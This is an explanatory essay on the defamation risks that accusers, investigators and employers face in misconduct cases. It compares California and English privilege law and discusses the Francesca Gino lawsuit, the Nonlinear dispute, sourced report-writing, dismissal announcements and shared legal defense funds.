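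When a recruiter calls a California lab for a reference on a former manager, the lab can say that it would not rehire him because it determined he had harassed someone. Littler's *California Enacts Privileged Communication Law Regarding Sexual Harassment* explains that the legislature required the absence of malice because some state senators worried that the change would protect invented claims meant to ruin a person's reputation. If the lab's head of personnel adds, "I hear he did it at his last job too," she needs reasonable grounds for that as well. English law also gives references qualified privilege, but the privilege is no defense when a former employee sues in negligence over a careless reference.

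Once the engineer posts publicly, she can no longer defend herself on the ground that her readers have a legitimate interest in the matter, because most of them don't. In California, section 47.1 still covers her account of what the manager did to her. It doesn't cover claims about things she didn't experience, such as "he does this to every junior woman," or a friend who repeats her story. In England, she would need to prove that what she said is true or use the opinion or public-interest defense.

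| Setting | Harassment, California | Hidden test scores, California | Either accusation, England |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint to the board | Qualified privilege | Qualified privilege | Qualified privilege |
| Reference call | Qualified privilege | Qualified privilege if the lab has credible evidence | Qualified privilege, but the lab must take care |
| Public post | Section 47.1 for her own experience | Truth or opinion, and perhaps early dismissal | Truth, opinion or public interest |

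An engineer sued for defamation can use California's early-dismissal procedure more easily for a public post than for a private complaint, because a complaint about one manager may not concern a public issue. Privilege protects the private complaint more firmly, but the engineer may have to defend the lawsuit for longer before a judge applies it.

### Francesca Gino's lawsuit

In 2021 three professors who write Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, alleged to Harvard Business School that Francesca Gino, a professor who studied why people lie and cheat, had used fabricated data in several studies. Harvard investigated, concluded that she had committed research misconduct, and put her on leave. The three professors published their analysis in 2023. Gino denies the allegations.

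That August, Gino sued Harvard and the Data Colada bloggers for $25 million, according to *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino’s Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada* (Byrne, 2024). Her claims included breach of contract, defamation, conspiracy to defame and gender discrimination. Harvard asked the court to dismiss most of the claims, but not the discrimination claim (The Harvard Crimson, 2023). The bloggers asked the court to dismiss all the claims against them.

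The ACLU's *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023) describes how the group urged the court to protect opinions when the people expressing them share the underlying facts. The three professors sued in the case had published the anomalies they found, so other researchers could check their reasoning.

The lawsuit also spread the accusation further. In March 2024, Judge Myong Joun ordered the release of Harvard's internal report with Gino's health information removed, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The public could then read the evidence against her in far more detail.

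In September 2024, Judge Joun dismissed the defamation claims against Harvard and the bloggers but let the contract claim continue. He found that Harvard had not defamed Gino by publicizing her leave or by contacting her colleagues about anomalies in her data. Bloomberg Law's *Harvard Professor's Defamation Claim Tossed by Federal Judge* (2024) quotes his view that Harvard's retraction notices to journals "do not directly accuse Professor Gino of data fraud" and disclose at length what Harvard relied on. The ruling did not establish that the accusations were true.

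Joun refused to make Gino pay the bloggers' legal bills, according to Poets&Quants' *Francesca Gino Wins a Round in Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (2025). Harvard had already revoked her tenure in May 2025 (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*). Harvard has also filed a defamation claim against her, alleging that she gave it a falsified dataset to rebut the allegations.

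In early November 2026, Judge Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims, so no December trial was needed. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*, reports that Joun found Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis." The business school had adopted a new misconduct policy as it began looking into her work. Joun thought the timing deserved scrutiny but found no proof that the school designed the policy to target her. He emphasized that he had not decided whether she committed misconduct.

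Later that month, Gino asked the judge to reconsider only his ruling on the contract claim. Chavez and Devine Guzmán report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (2026) that she argues he used the wrong standard, because her contract did not tell courts to defer to Harvard's judgment. She also argues that he undermined Harvard's own requirement of clear and convincing evidence. Her lawyers say three of the papers were older than the policy's usual six-year limit, but Harvard's integrity officer had treated them as timely because she had cited them more recently. The court has not entered a final judgment. Harvard's defamation claim and its request for sanctions over allegations that she destroyed evidence are still pending.

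Gino's contract claim lasted two years longer than her defamation claims. An accused person may therefore do better by disputing the procedure than by disputing what people said, though Gino has so far lost both arguments. The bloggers' experience should encourage accusers to publish their evidence, but it also shows that accusers may have to pay for a legal defense even if they win.

### The Nonlinear dispute

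Nonlinear is a small nonprofit that has run an incubator and other AI safety projects. Its founders, Kat Woods, Emerson Spartz and Drew Spartz, lived and traveled with some of their staff. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who had managed a shared office for people in the field, published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*. He wrote that two former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe, had "quite horrendous experiences" of low pay, isolation and intimidation. Nonlinear denies most of these allegations.

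Pace had spent 100 to 200 hours on the investigation and interviewed 10 to 15 people. He told readers at the top that much of his information came from searching for negative information, not from trying to give a balanced picture. He also disclosed that he would pay each woman $5,000 of his own money after publication, for her time and courage.

Pace had talked with Woods in March, but he got the women's permission to publish before he sent the founders his long list of concerns and spent about three hours on a call with them. He then sent Emerson Spartz a paraphrase of their answers and reported that Spartz had called it a "Good summary!" Nonlinear objects that he left out the rest of the reply, in which Spartz wrote that some points still needed clarification and that the draft contained dozens of false claims Nonlinear could disprove.

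Nonlinear asked for about a week to gather its evidence. When Pace and his colleagues refused, Nonlinear threatened to sue for libel, but Pace published anyway. Nonlinear's full reply came three months later, with an appendix of about 200 pages.

| In Pace's post | Nonlinear's answer | What could help settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice said Woods asked her to bring illegal drugs across a border | Woods asked for legal medicine from a pharmacy | The messages, and the law in each country |
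| Chloe received $1,000 a month and had basic expenses covered, which Pace called tiny pay | The whole package was worth about $70,000 a year | The contract and expense records |
| Alice said nobody would fetch her vegan food while she was ill | The founders offered to cook for her, and bought some | Messages and receipts |
| Woods threatened Alice's career to silence her | Woods warned that she would answer false rumors with her own side | The complete exchange of texts |

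Pace published Nonlinear's denial about the food but not a denial about the drugs. Some of these disputes are also about how to describe facts that both sides accept. Both agree that Chloe received $1,000 a month plus expenses, but a contract can't show whether free travel makes up for a small salary.

Pace's defenders argued that waiting would expose the women to a week of pressure while nobody else knew what was happening. They saw the threat of a lawsuit as more evidence of intimidation. They also thought that critics who had to negotiate with every organization they wrote about would soon give up, and that Nonlinear could answer in public afterward.

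Nonlinear replied that it had threatened to sue only because it had tried everything else and Pace would not look at its evidence. The founders said they wanted to delay the post, not stop it. But they had threatened to sue if Pace published the draft as it stood, and his colleagues took this as a demand to change it. Other critics of the post pointed out that readers rarely return to a story after three months, so a later reply can't undo the first impression.

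Pace should probably have waited. Several of his most damaging claims depended on messages and contracts that already existed, and he could have asked for them within a few days while keeping a firm publication date. The women's fear was a good reason to limit the delay and arrange help for them during it, but a weaker reason to refuse to look at documents, since the founders already knew he planned to publish. Nonlinear took three months to reply, which suggests a week would not have settled everything, but a week could have settled whether the post should describe a request for "illegal drugs."

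Refusing evidence can also be a legal mistake. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper that had failed to interview a key witness or listen to a recording that might have disproved its story. The court held that deliberately avoiding the truth can help prove actual malice. It is unknown whether Pace's conduct came near that standard, because Nonlinear never sued, saying it thought a lawsuit would increase the risk of an AI catastrophe.

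The threat was also a mistake, because it made a reasonable request for time look like coercion and gave Pace's side a reason to publish faster. A better letter would have attached the three or four strongest documents, identified the sentences they contradicted, and asked for corrections by a date before publication. Nonlinear's eventual reply also had some of the faults that Nonlinear had complained about. In it, Nonlinear made personal claims about Alice's mental health and her past accusations but removed details, so readers could not check many of the claims and Alice could not answer fully without giving up her anonymity.

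### Rewriting an accusation as sourced fact

An investigator can avoid much of this trouble in how she writes. Suppose her draft contains this sentence:

> The team lead faked the safety results so that the model could launch.

She can't show what he wanted, "faked" could mean several things, and his answer is missing. A version that would survive a challenge is longer:

> The team ran the test twelve times between March 3 and March 10 (exhibit 4). The scores ranged from 14 to 31 percent. The report the team lead signed on March 12 gives only the 14 percent score (exhibit 7). He told the investigator that a scoring bug had inflated the other eleven. An engineer from another team rescored those runs and found the bug in nine (exhibit 9). The other two scores were 23 and 26 percent, above the policy's limit of 20. When asked about them on April 2, the team lead said he did not remember them.

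Each fact now has a source readers can check, and the team lead's explanation appears beside the evidence against it. If he threatens to sue, he has to say which sentence is wrong.

The investigator still has to reach a conclusion, because a report that only lists facts leaves readers to guess. If a message shows that he had opened both scores on March 11, she could write, "The investigator finds it more likely than not that he knew the report left out two valid scores above the limit." This sentence states the standard of proof and claims no more than the evidence supports. Without the message, she might only be able to find that the report was incomplete.

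Lawyers who fear a defamation suit may soften "he deleted the file" to "the file became unavailable," which protects nobody if the logs show that he deleted it. The investigator should state her findings as directly as the evidence allows. She should also send the report only to people who need it, because sending it to the whole company could lose the privilege that covered it when it went to the board.

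### When an employer announces a dismissal

The accused can also sue an organization that publicly explains why it dismissed him. A vague explanation is not necessarily safer than a specific one. If an organization says only that someone left for "unethical conduct," it may argue that this is an opinion, but it has disclosed no facts to support it.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. If one of them sued in California over that statement, the company could defend it as true but would probably have to produce evidence it has so far kept private. The researcher would also have to give OpenAI's lawyers their own messages. Both sides therefore have reasons to avoid a suit, whoever is right.

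Harvard's success in 2024 suggests that an employer is safer announcing a plain fact, such as a person's leave, and giving the basis for its conclusion if it has to say more. A lab might name the type of file an engineer sent to an outside evaluator, identify the clause it believes she breached, and say that, according to her, her manager approved sending it. If it can't include that much, it should announce only that she has left.

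Many employers give references that confirm only a job title and dates, so a manager who harassed people can move to another lab that knows nothing about it and harass people there. California's privilege for references reduces the legal risk of an honest reference, but confirming only the title and dates carries almost no risk, so a cautious lawyer may still prefer it.

### Indemnities and legal funds

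An indemnity is a promise to pay somebody's legal costs and any damages if they are sued. An outside investigator should have one in her contract before she starts, or the accused may be able to pressure her into weaker findings by threatening to sue. It should continue after her contract ends, so that the lab can't withdraw it if it dislikes her report. It should exclude statements she knows to be false and require her to have put the allegations to the accused.

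Accusers need help more, since they usually have less money and can't spread the cost over other clients. California's fee rules help only at the end of a case, but a lawyer may want payment at the start. A crowdfunding campaign raised more than $300,000 for the three Data Colada authors. A junior engineer who complains privately and has no readers could not count on similar support.

Twenty AI safety nonprofits could share a legal defense fund. As a hypothetical example, if they handle 40 misconduct cases a year in total, one case in 40 leads to a lawsuit, and the average defense costs $200,000, each nonprofit would pay $10,000 a year. One full trial could empty the fund, so it would need a reserve or insurance. A larger organization may not need a shared fund. Pace's employer, Lightcone, had an annual budget of $3 million to $4 million and expected to be able to pay for a defense itself.

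Free legal help could make accusers careless, and it could put an accused person who has to pay for a lawyer at a disadvantage. The fund could discourage careless accusations by having an outside lawyer check for a reasonable basis before it pays for more than initial advice. It could reduce the disadvantage to the accused by paying for ten hours of advice for them in every case, which is enough to answer an allegation or ask for a correction. It should not pay for either side to start a lawsuit.

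### What the falsely accused have left

People who defend threats to sue often say that defamation law is the only remedy a falsely accused person has. This is close to true for someone accused on a public forum by a person outside his workplace. They share no employer he can appeal to, there is no investigator to question, and the website's operators may leave the post up indefinitely. An at-will employee whose lab announces a false reason for firing her may also have no other claim. Telling such people never to threaten a lawsuit would leave them dependent on their accusers' goodwill.

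But defamation law often fails people who are falsely accused, too. Under qualified privilege, they get no compensation if a colleague made the false accusation honestly and reasonably. In the United States, an accused public figure can prove that a statement was false and still lose because its author believed it. A lawsuit may also take years, spread the accusation and end without a decision on whether the accusation was true.

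Most falsely accused people want a quick correction more than damages. A lab can provide one through an appeal and a written clearance. Forums and event organizers can require authors to ask the accused for comment, give them a few days to provide documents, and put the reply at the top of the original post. The more reliable these remedies are, the less reason an innocent person has to threaten a lawsuit. They won't stop a determined liar, and someone who has tried them without success should still be able to sue.
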